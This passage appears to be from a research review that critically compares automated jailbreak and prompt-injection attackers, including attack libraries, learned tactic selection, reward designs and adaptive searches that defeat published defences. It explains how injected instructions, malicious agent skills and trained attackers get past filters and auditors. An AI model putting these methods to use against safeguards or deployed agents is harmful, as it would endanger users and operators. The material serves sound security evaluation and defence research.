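The two zeros may also have different causes. When FAR.AI sent its requests without any jailbreak, a check blocked all of them before Claude Fable 5 could answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, such checks blocked at least 80% of the biology and cyber requests but no more than 20% in the other domains, where most refusals came from the model itself. If the jailbreaks failed in the same places, Claude's zero mainly reflects the check, and the sweep hardly tested how well the model itself would resist an attacker who got past it.

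FAR.AI ran these two models at a medium reasoning setting in the first stage and the others at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference put these two at a disadvantage and does not explain their zeros. The results are limited because FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate and tested only chat models, without tools.

### Planning over a library of single steps

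FAR.AI's variants are static, but a structured attacker can also be adaptive. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses such an attacker against agents that work across many tools and databases. The attacker chooses from 1,986 "atom attacks", each a single request to the agent, in 349 simulated environments such as a gene therapy database or a company's remote-access system.

An atom has four fields: a description the planner can search, the environment where the atom applies, a prompt template with slots, and a list of the facts needed to fill those slots, such as a user ID. Language models wrote the atoms in advance for three roles. Scouts look for information, seeders change something that will help later, and exploiters do the damage. Lu and colleagues count 551 scout, 139 seeder and 1,283 exploiter attacks. These add up to 1,973, which is 13 short of the total, and they do not explain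 the difference.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, plans the attack. The system records every useful fact that the agent reveals. At each step, the planner searches the library for atoms related to this record, groups them by purpose and narrows them down to 20 or 30. It then scores each atom a, given the record b:

V(b, a) = w₁ × Score(a) + w₂ × EntityUsage(b, a) + w₃ × StrategicBonus(a)

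Score(a) reflects how often the atom worked in earlier tests and how much harm it did. EntityUsage is the share of the required facts that the attacker already has. An atom that needs a patient number and a staff login gets 0.5 if the attacker knows only the patient number. The bonus rewards breakthroughs, such as reaching an environment for the first time. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The system fills in the slots of the highest-scoring atom and sends it to the agent. After repeated failures, the planner goes back to an earlier point and tries another route.

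Because every step is a labelled atom, researchers can use the log to see where an attack got stuck. In one case, the attacker obtained a list of employees, persuaded the agent to withdraw one person's remote access, and then failed eight times in a row because the later environments required face scans or fingerprints and the attacker had only employee numbers. It is hard to say how much credit the agent deserves for these failures, because the library may have held no atom that could use an employee number in those environments, and a free-text attacker could have asked for something else.

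Lu and colleagues ran 100 attack chains against each of twelve models from 2024 and 2025. Their attack success rate counts single steps, including steps on routes that the planner later abandoned. It was 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Grok 4 and 62% for GPT-5, and reached 83% for Qwen3-235B. The twelve rates average 67.5%, which Lu and colleagues describe in their abstract as over 68% of long-chain exploits getting past the defences. They do not report how often the attacker completed a chain.

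Lu and colleagues also find that severity grows faster than chain length, from about 1.5 points for one step to more than 10 for five. The scoring favours this result because it adds up the rewards of the steps, and longer chains have more steps. Also, when a planned five-step chain failed, they counted its longest successful part instead. The five-step group therefore contains only fully successful chains, while the failures ended up in the shorter groups.

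A test with other language models as planners gives better evidence that planning matters, since severity rose more steeply for the more capable planners. But Lu and colleagues compare planners only with one another, not with random choice from the same library. FAR.AI did make that comparison for its expert.

Small differences between models in DREAM are not reliable. In three runs against Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate varied from 76% to 83%. Adding safety instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its rate from 76% to 83%, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that such defences can backfire, but a change of that size could be chance. The planner also chose each step in response to what the model had just done, so a gap between two models can come from the different attacks they faced or from their defences.

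### Replaying the same attacks

Replay removes this second cause. A tester records a set of attacks once and sends the same messages in the same order to every target. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a team of five agents, all using the same model, that runs a simulated nuclear power plant. The attacker writes to the team for up to ten turns as an outsider, a supposed colleague, a supplier or a compromised assistant program. The simulator tracks six safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and the attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

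DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the recorded messages in free text, guided by a catalogue of strategies such as false authority and urgency, and adapted each message to the result of the last. The recordings form a static attack, but each session keeps its strategy label, so Lee and colleagues can still compare strategies. On replay, false authority succeeded in 22.6% of its sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and in 6.5% against Qwen3.5-35B.

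For two of its four models, the paper also reports results with new attacks written for each model. The middle row of this table leaves out one of the eight combinations of plant condition and defences, for a reason explained below.

| Share of sessions in which the attack succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks, all eight settings | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Fresh attacks, seven settings | 26.8% | 36.7% |
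| Replay of 149 recorded sessions | 11.4% | 8.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks clearly weaker than GPT-5.4-mini against fresh attacks. On replay the order is reversed, although the difference is only 17 sessions to 13. Haiku may have faced better attacks the first time, but the set of sessions also changed. In the setting with a safety adviser, every guardrail switched on and the plant running normally, fresh attacks succeeded in 1.4% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 43.1% against Haiku. The replay set contains no sessions from that setting, which alone accounts for about 4 of the original 14 points between the models.

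Lee and colleagues also removed sessions with fewer than three attacker turns, although they note that almost all breaches happen within the first three. The filter discarded any attack that succeeded in one or two turns, which would lower the rates for both models. Replay probably lowers them further, because each recorded message responds to what an earlier target did and may not fit if the new target does something else.

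For these reasons, replay "does not estimate the maximum vulnerability of each defender" to an attacker who adapts to that defender, as Lee and colleagues write. Some of the sessions also came from attacks on one particular model, so the set may over-represent attacks that exploit that model's weaknesses.

Replay allows a session-by-session comparison of the models. Of the 149 sessions, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues infer that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses, and that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could have blocked every attack in the set. But because each model went through the set only once, the results fit random failure about as well as they fit distinct weaknesses. If each model failed at random, at its own overall rate and independently of the others, about 55 sessions would defeat at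 least one model and practically none would defeat all four. Repeating the replay with different random seeds would show whether the same sessions keep defeating the same model.

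## Experiments that change the attacker's menu

Replay keeps the attacks fixed to compare targets. Researchers who want to know how a list of moves affects the attacker have to keep the target and the method fixed and change the list. Few have done this, but four studies vary some part of the attacker's choices. In two of them, an attacker with more options had fewer successes.

### Five edits against ten

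Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained a small network to choose among RLbreaker's five edits, then added five more: demanding a fixed output format, inserting random tokens, asking for an answer in a foreign language followed by an English translation, claiming a professional role, and shuffling the sentences while adding typos. They chose the new edits because earlier work had found them effective.

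Each episode starts from a template in a queue of handwritten jailbreaks. The helper model, which has half a billion parameters, rewrites the template according to the chosen edit. Software then inserts harmful questions into the rewritten template and sends the resulting prompts to the target. The researchers used 20 of the 520 questions in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

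The paper tests two learning methods, PPO and DDQN. PPO makes an edit more likely if it brought more reward than expected, while DDQN estimates the future reward of every edit and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Both did worse with ten edits to choose from than with five. The paper shows this in learning curves but does not state the size of the gap.

A perfect learner would do no worse with the longer list, since it could ignore the added options. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that more options make exploration and credit assignment harder when training data is limited. For episodes of up to five steps, the longer list raises the number of possible sequences from 3,905 to 111,110. Training on all 520 questions also gave lower success than training on 20, which fits this explanation.

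But the new edits may be worse. An untrained network chooses more or less at random, so about half of its early choices are new edits. If these rarely work, or if the small helper can't carry them out, the success rate starts lower and training has to make up the difference. Choosing at random from each list would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run. If random choice also did worse with ten edits, the edits would be the cause, and if only the trained network did worse, the problem would be in learning.

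The measure of success may also understate how well the new edits work. Software converts the target's answer and a reference answer into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The attack succeeds if the two vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means they point in the same direction) and the answer contains no refusal words. Two of the new edits change the answer's form, one to JSON and the other to Korean followed by English, which may make it less similar to the reference even if it is equally harmful. The 512-token limit on answers could also cut off the translation.

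The measure can also overcount successes. The reference answers came from a model without safety training, but some may still be refusals, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge can inflate the success rate. Their one printed example of a jailbreak starts from a question about teaching children to access and use firearms. The answer counted as a success, with a similarity of 0.93, but it is largely safety advice for parents about checking the law, finding a qualified instructor and storing guns safely.

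They also compared two rewards. The dense reward is the similarity score, so an attempt closer to the reference earns more even if it fails. The sparse reward counts only answers that pass the threshold. The table gives success rates with 95% intervals for the trained attackers.

| Target | Unmodified questions | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
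| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny Aya, 3 billion | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The abstract lists dense rewards as a main driver of success, but the table supports this only weakly. The dense reward beats the sparse one by about 4 points on the two Llama models, where the intervals overlap, and trails it by 17 and 10 points on the others. It scored higher in every test where a separate safety filter screened the questions and answers. Mohammedalamen and colleagues think an attacker facing a tough target almost never passes the threshold, so the sparse reward gives it nothing to learn from.

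The formulas in the appendix suggest another reason why the order changes. In them, the dense reward depends on the single best answer among the questions tested together, although the main text calls it an average. The sparse reward is the share of questions that pass, which is almost exactly the success rate in the table, so an attacker trained on it is trained on almost the same measure used to evaluate it. On Qwen3, the choice of reward made a difference of 17 points, so a result about the length of the list under one reward may not hold under another.

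The result for the longer list is still a good reason not to assume that more options make a stronger attacker at the same budget, since it appeared with two learning methods over five seeds. It doesn't establish how many options a benchmark should offer, because the targets were all small and only one set of additions was tested, with a measure that may have penalised it.

### Seventeen edits and a more informative reward

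*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates against reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its attacker works from a list of 17 edits. One merges two templates, six change the wording or structure, and ten add a short persuasive cue, such as an appeal to authority or to the reader's emotions. GPT-4 carries out the edits, and the attacker may apply up to five in a row per request.

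The reward, which gives the method its name, AGR, comes from the target's attention, the weights that set how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, of which 42 succeeded. In the successful attempts, harmful words tended to receive a smaller share of the attention paid to the prompt, and a larger share of the attention paid to the written reasoning. A straight line drawn through a plot of these two shares separates the successes from the failures fairly well. The reward is the distance from that line:

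r = (w · (APₚ, APᵣ) + b) / ‖w‖

APₚ and APᵣ are the two shares, and w and b define the line. The reward is positive on the side of the line with the successes and negative on the other, so a failed attempt near the line gets a higher reward than one far from it, and the attacker can learn from both. The tester needs access to the target's internals, which companies do not provide for their closed models.

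Lin and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The last column gives the average number of edits in the successful attacks.

| Attacker on Qwen3-8B | Success rate | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the attention reward | 96% | 1.71 |
| Trained with GPT-4's harmfulness score as reward | 88% | 2.45 |
| Trained with 1 for success and 0 for failure | 82% | 3.10 |
| One fixed edit, used every time | 74% | 2.80 |
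| Random choice from all 17 edits | 64% | 4.53 |

An attacker that used the whole list without learning did worse than one that repeated a single well-chosen edit, the *multi-step planner*. This edit rewrites the template to encourage a step-by-step answer. The paper does not explain how the researchers picked it. If they picked it because it had done well, the 74% already includes something learned from earlier results.

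Training with the plain success signal scored 18 points higher than random choice, and the two richer rewards scored 6 and 14 points higher than the plain signal. So a little over half of the 32-point gap between random choice and the full method came from learning from success alone, and the rest came from better feedback. The rates in the paper's main comparison are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 test requests. With 150 requests, the 18-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points and is clearly more than chance. The 8-point gap between the plain learner and the fixed edit has a margin of about 9, so the study does not establish that learning from success alone beats one good edit.

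The five-edit limit may also make random choice look worse than it would with a larger budget. Successful attacks used 4.53 edits on average, so more than half of them must have used all five. Many of the failed attacks might have worked with a sixth or seventh edit.

None of these runs varies the number of edits available to a trained attacker. Lin and colleagues write that the persuasion edits consistently improve the success rate, but they did not train an attacker without them. In the one case they describe in detail, the attack succeeded after *shorten* and the *multi-step planner*, neither of which is a persuasion edit. The study therefore does not contradict the finding that ten edits did worse than five. It also used a far more capable helper, GPT-4, which can presumably make complicated edits that a half-billion-parameter model would get wrong. Its judge, also GPT-4, is more credible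 too, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96 of 100 answers.

### The same attacks without their names

The language h4rm3l allows a different experiment, because a researcher can remove its named techniques without making any attack impossible. Doumbouya and colleagues define a primitive as a function that takes a text and returns another, with settings such as the language to translate into. A program chains several primitives, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Because a program does not contain the harmful request, a researcher can run it on any request, and its success rate is the share of requests on which it works.

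Most primitives in the library are named techniques, such as encoding the text in Base64 or splitting it into pieces, but two are generic. One puts any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python function on it. These two alone let a programmer build every attack that the named primitives allow.

A language model writes the programs. In each round it sees 15 example programs from a pool and proposes 20 new ones. Software tests each valid proposal on five harmful requests and adds those that beat the pool's average. The best of three ways to select the examples gives each program a random priority drawn from a Beta distribution:

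Beta(λts, λt(1 − s))

In this formula, s is the program's success rate, t is the round number and λ is a constant. The average priority is s, and its variance is s(1 − s) / (λt + 1), which shrinks as t grows. So the search often uses weak programs as examples in early rounds and concentrates on successful ones later.

With the full language, the 20 best programs reached an average success rate above 80% against GPT-4o by the tenth round, when the search had tested 200 programs. Doumbouya and colleagues then allowed only the two generic primitives and rewrote the example programs to match. The average stayed below 70% even after 80 rounds, when the restricted search had tested up to 1,600 programs.

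Each program was scored on five requests, so luck has a large effect on these scores. A program that works half the time will succeed on all five in 3% of cases, so the top 20 always include some lucky ones. But the generic search had eight times as many chances to be lucky, so luck should have narrowed the gap. The judge is a bigger concern, because it matched the human consensus on 78% of answers, and only 72% of the answers it called harmful were harmful.

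The subset inequality cannot explain the gap, because both searches could reach the same attacks. The named primitives must have made good attacks easier to find, which they could have done in several ways. A name replaces many lines of code, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. The code behind the name also contains a technique that someone already knew to work. And the name may suggest how to use the function. Doumbouya and colleagues favour this last explanation as one factor, and expect that replacing *RolePlayingDecorator* with a neutral name such as *AffixDecorator* would lead to worse programs, but they did not test this. Giving the same functions meaningless names would show how much the words contribute.

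Free code let the search go beyond the listed techniques, but in this case only to closely related ones. It produced attacks using Morse code, Pig Latin and a simple letter-shift cipher, none of which appeared in the first examples. Doumbouya and colleagues think that encodings in those examples, such as Base64, probably inspired these attacks.

Across 10,460 programs, attacks with more primitives also tended to succeed more often. But the search builds new programs from old successes, so longer programs may do better partly because they descend from better ones. This makes the result weaker evidence that combining techniques helps than it seems.

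### Learning across hundreds of millions of pairs

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, show that a list with millions of entries can be workable for a learner, even though ten edits were too many for another. They started from WildTeaming, a 2024 system that draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet. WildTeaming combines a request with tactics at random and has a language model write an attack from them. Zymet and colleagues kept the collection and the writing model but replaced the random choice with a learner.

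Their main experiment uses one tactic per attack, which allows about 672 million pairs. (The figure of 8 trillion in the paper and in Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* is for two tactics.) Each of 10,000 trials has five steps:

1. Software draws 500 pairs at random.
2. An encoder turns each text into numbers that represent its meaning. After compression, ten numbers remain for the request and ten for the tactic.
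3. A network with 2,201 weights predicts the success of each pair from these 20 numbers.
4. The system draws a score for each pair from a bell curve around the prediction and selects the pair with the highest score. The curve is wider for kinds of pair that the system has rarely tried, so these sometimes win.
5. The writing model, Mixtral 8x7B, turns the pair into an attack. Llama Guard 2 judges the target's answer, and the network adjusts its weights.

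A bandit is a learner that makes one choice at a time and sees the reward only for that choice. Zymet and colleagues ran a "subtle" bandit that explores widely and an "aggressive" one that returns more often to choices that have worked.

| Success rate over 10,000 trials | Random pairs | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
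| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Help Net Security reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random choice, which is true of the aggressive version. The subtle version raised it by between 35% and 76%.

In 10,000 trials the bandit tries fewer than two in every 100,000 pairs, and the system blocks a pair from reuse once it has succeeded, so remembering individual pairs doesn't help the network. It has to predict how a new pair will perform from the results of similar ones, and it can do this because the encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. When Zymet and colleagues switched to BERT, an older encoder that organises meanings less well, the bandit learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate on Mistral-7B. The list was the same in both runs, so the difference came from how the encoder represented the options.

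RLbreaker treats its edits as separate options, so a reward for *shorten* gives no direct information about *expand*, and each edit added to the list needs its own trials.

The bandit chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic, so part of the increase in its success rates comes from which requests it chooses. On Llama-3-70B, random choice had 876 successes with 864 different requests, while the aggressive bandit had 4,500 successes but only 1,052 different requests. The subtle bandit had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but covered 1,321 requests. A tester who wants to know how many different harmful requests get through would choose the subtle version, despite its much lower success rate.

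Zymet and colleagues note that the aggressive bandit narrowed its range of requests but hardly its range of tactics, and conclude that their targets guard against particular kinds of request more than particular tactics. If so, the bandit may succeed largely by picking requests that a model would answer anyway. It could also have learned to pick requests on which Llama Guard 2 tends to raise false alarms, since false alarms earn the bandit the same reward as real successes.

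Tests on a second target fit this reading. A subtle bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 18.4% of trials on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 15.5% for one trained on Llama-3-70B itself, so what it had learned was not specific to one model.

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the bandit could choose only the tactic. It succeeded on all 400 requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, but it had 150 attempts at each request, after 10,000 training trials. An attack with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 150 attempts 95% of the time. Zymet and colleagues took the figures for rival methods from an earlier paper and did not run random tactics under the same rules, so the result does not show how much the learned choice of tactics helped.

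Another version of the experiment used three tactics per attack, which raised the number of combinations to about 10^17. On Llama-3.3-70B, random choice had 1,771 successes, close to the earlier 1,830, while the aggressive bandit fell from 5,579 to 3,711 at the same setting. Random choice serves here as a control, which the experiment with ten edits lacked. Because its result barely changed, the average quality of the options was probably about the same, and the bandit's decline suggests that the learning problem became harder. The evidence is limited to one reported run of each kind, and the drop was much smaller on Mistral-7B, where the settings also differed. Although the larger space lowered the bandit's success rate on Llama-3.3-70B, its successes covered more requests, 2,725 instead of 1,900.

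### When a menu helps a learner

A list can raise an attacker's score by containing techniques that already work or by dividing the problem so that the attacker learns faster from its rewards. Choosing from the list at random measures mostly the first effect. On Qwen3-8B, random choice succeeded on 64% of requests, so most of the trained attacker's success did not require training. The list alone does not account for that 64%, because GPT-4 wrote the edited text and the attack began from a jailbreak template. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also started from handwritten templates, so in both studies people had supplied a large part of the attack before the learner made any choices.

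Learning benefits most clearly when trying one option gives information about others. Zymet and colleagues' bandit could use a vast list because success with one pair raised its estimate for similar pairs. In h4rm3l, the options' names may have the same effect, since the model that writes the programs has seen role-play and Base64 in its training data and can guess which options work well together. Adding options takes few extra trials if they resemble ones the attacker has already tried. Unrelated options take more trials, and adding them helps only if some are better than the old ones and the budget is large enough to find out which.

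If a trained attacker does no better than random choice or one fixed technique at the same budget, the benchmark measures which techniques its designers knew. Such a test can still be useful, as FAR.AI's sweep is, but its score will change whenever someone edits the list of techniques. To check for this, a designer can run random choice, the best single technique and the trained attacker on the same requests, then repeat all three with a shorter list. The designer has to choose the best single technique using other requests, since choosing it on the test requests would give it an unfair advantage. None of the four studies made all of these comparisons.

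## Restricted and open attackers against the same defences

The experiments described so far changed the list but still restricted the attacker to it. To test whether free-text attackers find what restricted attackers miss, researchers have to run both against the same defence. In most studies that do this, the attackers also differ in other ways. The free-text attacker may see the target's replies, get more tries, run on a stronger language model or know how the defence works, any of which can raise the success rate by itself.

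### Rewrite rules and open-ended search

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, distinguish two kinds of search in which a language model keeps rewriting an injection until it works. One kind limits the model to predefined rewrite rules, as in an attack called Strategy. The other lets the model write anything, and they say it often achieves a higher success rate, though they give no figure.

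Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, introduced Strategy along with a platform for testing prompt injections on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering a question from a document. The attacker hides an instruction in the document, for instance to show the user a phishing link or a false error message. Strategy has two phases:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrites the instruction several times under each of ten rules, for example as a note from the document's author. Software sends each version to the defended target and stops at the first success.
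2. If every version fails, the software picks one per rule, and the model revises it in the light of what happened. It makes the text less conspicuous if the defence detected it, and more commanding if the target ignored it. If the cause is unclear, the model works out its own explanation and writes a new version.

Strategy can send up to 10N + 20K queries for one test case, where N is the number of versions per rule and K is the number of rounds of revision. The 20K term comes from testing ten old texts and ten new ones in each round.

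Without a defence, Strategy succeeded in 99% of test cases on average. A fixed text that combines several known tricks succeeded in 72%, and the plain instruction in 56%. Against PISanitizer, a defence that tries to remove injections from the document, these rates fell to 86%, 4% and 11%, respectively. Each fixed text was tried once, without feedback, so the gaps combine the effects of adaptation and a larger budget. The results also provide no evidence for He and colleagues' remark, because the comparison included no open-ended search.

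*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared Strategy with two open-ended searches, PAIR and TAP. TAP develops several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and the tasks were the same 13 sets. Before each attempt, all three searches could optimise their text on the test case itself. The table gives the average share of single attempts that succeeded.

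| Attacker | How it arrives at its text | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Plain instruction | 4% |
| Combined | Fixed mix of known tricks | 7% |
| TAP | Open-ended search | 11% |
| PAIR | Open-ended search | 16% |
| Strategy | Ten rules, then guided revision | 21% |
| Standard GRPO | Trained free writer | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | Free writer, trained on defended and undefended models | 48% |
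| PISmith | Free writer, trained with two corrections | 87% |

Strategy beat both open-ended searches, PAIR and TAP, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues describe. Its lead over PAIR comes entirely from the six sets with long documents, where Strategy averaged 24% and PAIR 16%. On the seven sets with shorter texts, both averaged 19%. The overall gap may also be smaller than the table shows, because PAIR's 13 separate results average 18% and the table gives 16%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, Strategy did better than PAIR against all four models and better than TAP against three.

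This is weak evidence that restricting an attacker helps, because Strategy is hardly restricted. Its published procedure includes no check that the model has followed a rule, and the revision phase lets the model write whatever might work. Strategy is therefore, like PAIR, a free-text attacker that receives some advice. Its advice is specific to prompt injection, whereas PAIR and TAP began as jailbreak methods. This may explain the difference just as well as the rules do.

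Yin and Geng also helped design Strategy, so they may have been better at getting good results from it than from its rivals. All 13 of Strategy's success rates match those that Geng and colleagues report for a defence called SecAlign++, so the two papers probably report the same runs.

He et al. may have had a stronger open-ended search in mind. They put the genetic search by Nasr et al. in the same category, and that search succeeded in 96% of test cases against a larger Meta-SecAlign model. But it used tasks from AgentDojo, and its rewriting model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable than Qwen3-4B. Freedom to write is only one of several possible reasons for the gap between 21% and 96%. A clean test would run the same rewriting model twice with the same feedback and number of queries, using a program in one run to reject any text outside the rules. None of these studies includes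 such a test.

### The same freedom with different training

The last three attackers in the table are all allowed to write any text. They also share a base model, Qwen3-4B, and the same 100 training examples from one of the 13 task sets, but their success rates range from 5% to 87%. The weakest did worse than the fixed mix of known tricks, so being allowed to write any text helps an attacker little unless it can learn to do so effectively.

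The reason is that almost every early attempt fails, which leaves the attacker with very few rewards to learn from. In standard GRPO, the attacker writes a group of injections for the same case, and each receives a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then weights injection i by its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If one of ten injections succeeds, r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so the success gets a weight of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. If all ten fail, as happens in most groups against a strong defence, every weight is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from the rewards. When an injection does succeed, the attacker tends to copy its pattern and stop trying others.

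Yin and colleagues made two corrections. The first is a bonus for varied word choice, which grows when few injections succeed. The bonus applies only when variety has fallen below a set level, because a permanent one would push the attacker towards gibberish. The second correction multiplies the weight of each success by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − r̄) / τ

whenever r̄ is below a threshold τ. With a γ_max of 5 and, for illustration, a τ of 0.5, the single success in ten would count 4.2 times as much, raising its weight from 3 to 12.6. With only the multiplier, the attacker succeeded in 9% of attempts. With only the bonus, it reached 57%, and with both 87%.

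RL-Hammer, an earlier method, deals with the same shortage of successes by training against an undefended model alongside the defended one. This gives the attacker some early successes, but the attacker may learn little about the defence from an injection that works on an undefended model. Yin and colleagues suggest this is one reason RL-Hammer stopped at 48%.

Yin and colleagues report that PISmith used fewer queries to the target in total than the searches did, so a larger query budget does not obviously explain its lead over them. PISmith needs many queries during training, but it can then write an injection for a new case without training on that case.

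The result also depends on the attacker's training. On AgentDojo, none of six fixed templates succeeded in more than 2% of cases against GPT-5-nano. After training on AgentDojo's office tasks, PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts, and at least one of its ten attempts succeeded in 38% of cases. When Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second benchmark to its training, these figures rose to 52% and 75%. The second version found about twice as many weak cases, although the target and the attacker's freedom had not changed.

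### Random edits, one-shot writing and rewriting

*Proteus* (Zhou, 2026) uses both a menu and free writing in one experiment, with a different kind of target. A skill is a package of documentation and code that a user installs to give an agent new abilities. An auditor is a program that inspects the package before installation. The attack succeeds if a malicious skill passes the audit and then does verifiable harm in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Zhou compared four attackers against an auditor called SkillVetter, with GPT-5.4-mini running the agent.

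| Attacker | What it does | Feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks edits from a menu in each round | None | 28.6% |
| One-shot | Writes a whole skill once | None | 0% |
| Rewriting | Rewrites freely in each round | Auditor's pass or fail | 42.9% |
| Proteus | Revises text and code in each round | Auditor's detailed findings and a record of the sandbox run | 85% |

Random choice from the menu beat free-text writing, but the writer had only one try. A language model that could see the verdict and rewrite over several rounds beat the menu attacker. Proteus doubled the rewriter's score, but with much richer feedback. Each attacker differs from the previous one in feedback, number of tries or both, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing freely.

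The comparison may not even show that free rewriting works better than the menu. Zhou describes 20 starting skills per configuration, which fits the 85% figure (17 of 20), but no whole number out of 20 gives 28.6% or 42.9%. Those two figures would fit 2 of 7 and 3 of 7, in which case the two attackers differ by only one skill.

The result for Proteus is more informative because the rewriter had stopped improving. The rewriter reached 42.9% by the second round and was still there after ten. More tries with only a verdict as feedback did not help it, so Proteus probably benefited from its extra information or tools. The ability of the model behind Proteus had a less consistent effect. When Zhou replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Kimi-2.6, the number of successful skills fell from 17 to 11 in this configuration but rose from 16 to 18 with another agent model.

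Zhou also ran PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, in a mode that can rewrite a skill's documentation in any wording but leaves the code alone. Against a stricter auditor, AI-Infra-Guard, PyRIT succeeded with 5 of 20 skills and Proteus with 16. The gap partly reflects where each attacker could write. Zhou gives it as about eightfold per skill, but 16 is just over three times 5. The eightfold figure fits the success rates per attempt, which were 57 of 138 for Proteus and 5 of 100 for PyRIT. However, 138 is also the number of attempts Proteus made in a later phase, after it had already found a working attack.

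### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They chose whichever method they expected to work best against each defence, so their results cannot rank the defences or the methods. They used four methods:

- In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier injections, each with the target's response and a mark from 1 to 10 given by another model. It then writes eight new ones. The search keeps the best injections of different lengths and styles, so that one successful idea does not crowd out the rest. It may send 800 queries per test case.
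- In the learning attack, a language model without safety training gets five tries per session and sees the target's output and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions for every test case, and GRPO adjusts it between sessions.
- GCG, the gradient method from the comparison with PAIR, served against one defence only.
- Human contestants typed their own injections.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. Seven of the defences they tested on these cases are additions to an existing model. Spotlighting marks untrusted data so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor screen text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if any tool call appears in both runs. The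 table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
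| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. Data Sentinel detects injections by checking whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text. Its designers had reported almost no missed injections, but the learning attack evaded it in every case. The learning attack also succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injections, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Against RPO, a protective prompt designed to stop jailbreaks, it succeeded in 98% of cases and GCG succeeded in 96%.

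GPT-5 Mini's results show that a zero success rate for a single fixed attack can be weak evidence of security. The fixed attack never worked against the model, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. On a benchmark with only that attack, the undefended model would have appeared perfectly secure, and the benchmark could not have measured whether any defence helped. FAR.AI's two zeros are stronger evidence because they come from 1,500 different attacks, but those attacks were also static.

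Besides free text and feedback, the search had a powerful model to write its attacks and was allowed far more queries than the fixed attack, though it often needed only a small fraction of them. In the cases it solved, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 against undefended Gemini, 58 against undefended GPT-5 Mini, and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the highest median. The search's success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues did not run a menu-limited attacker with the same feedback and number of queries, so they cannot say how many of these successes needed free text.

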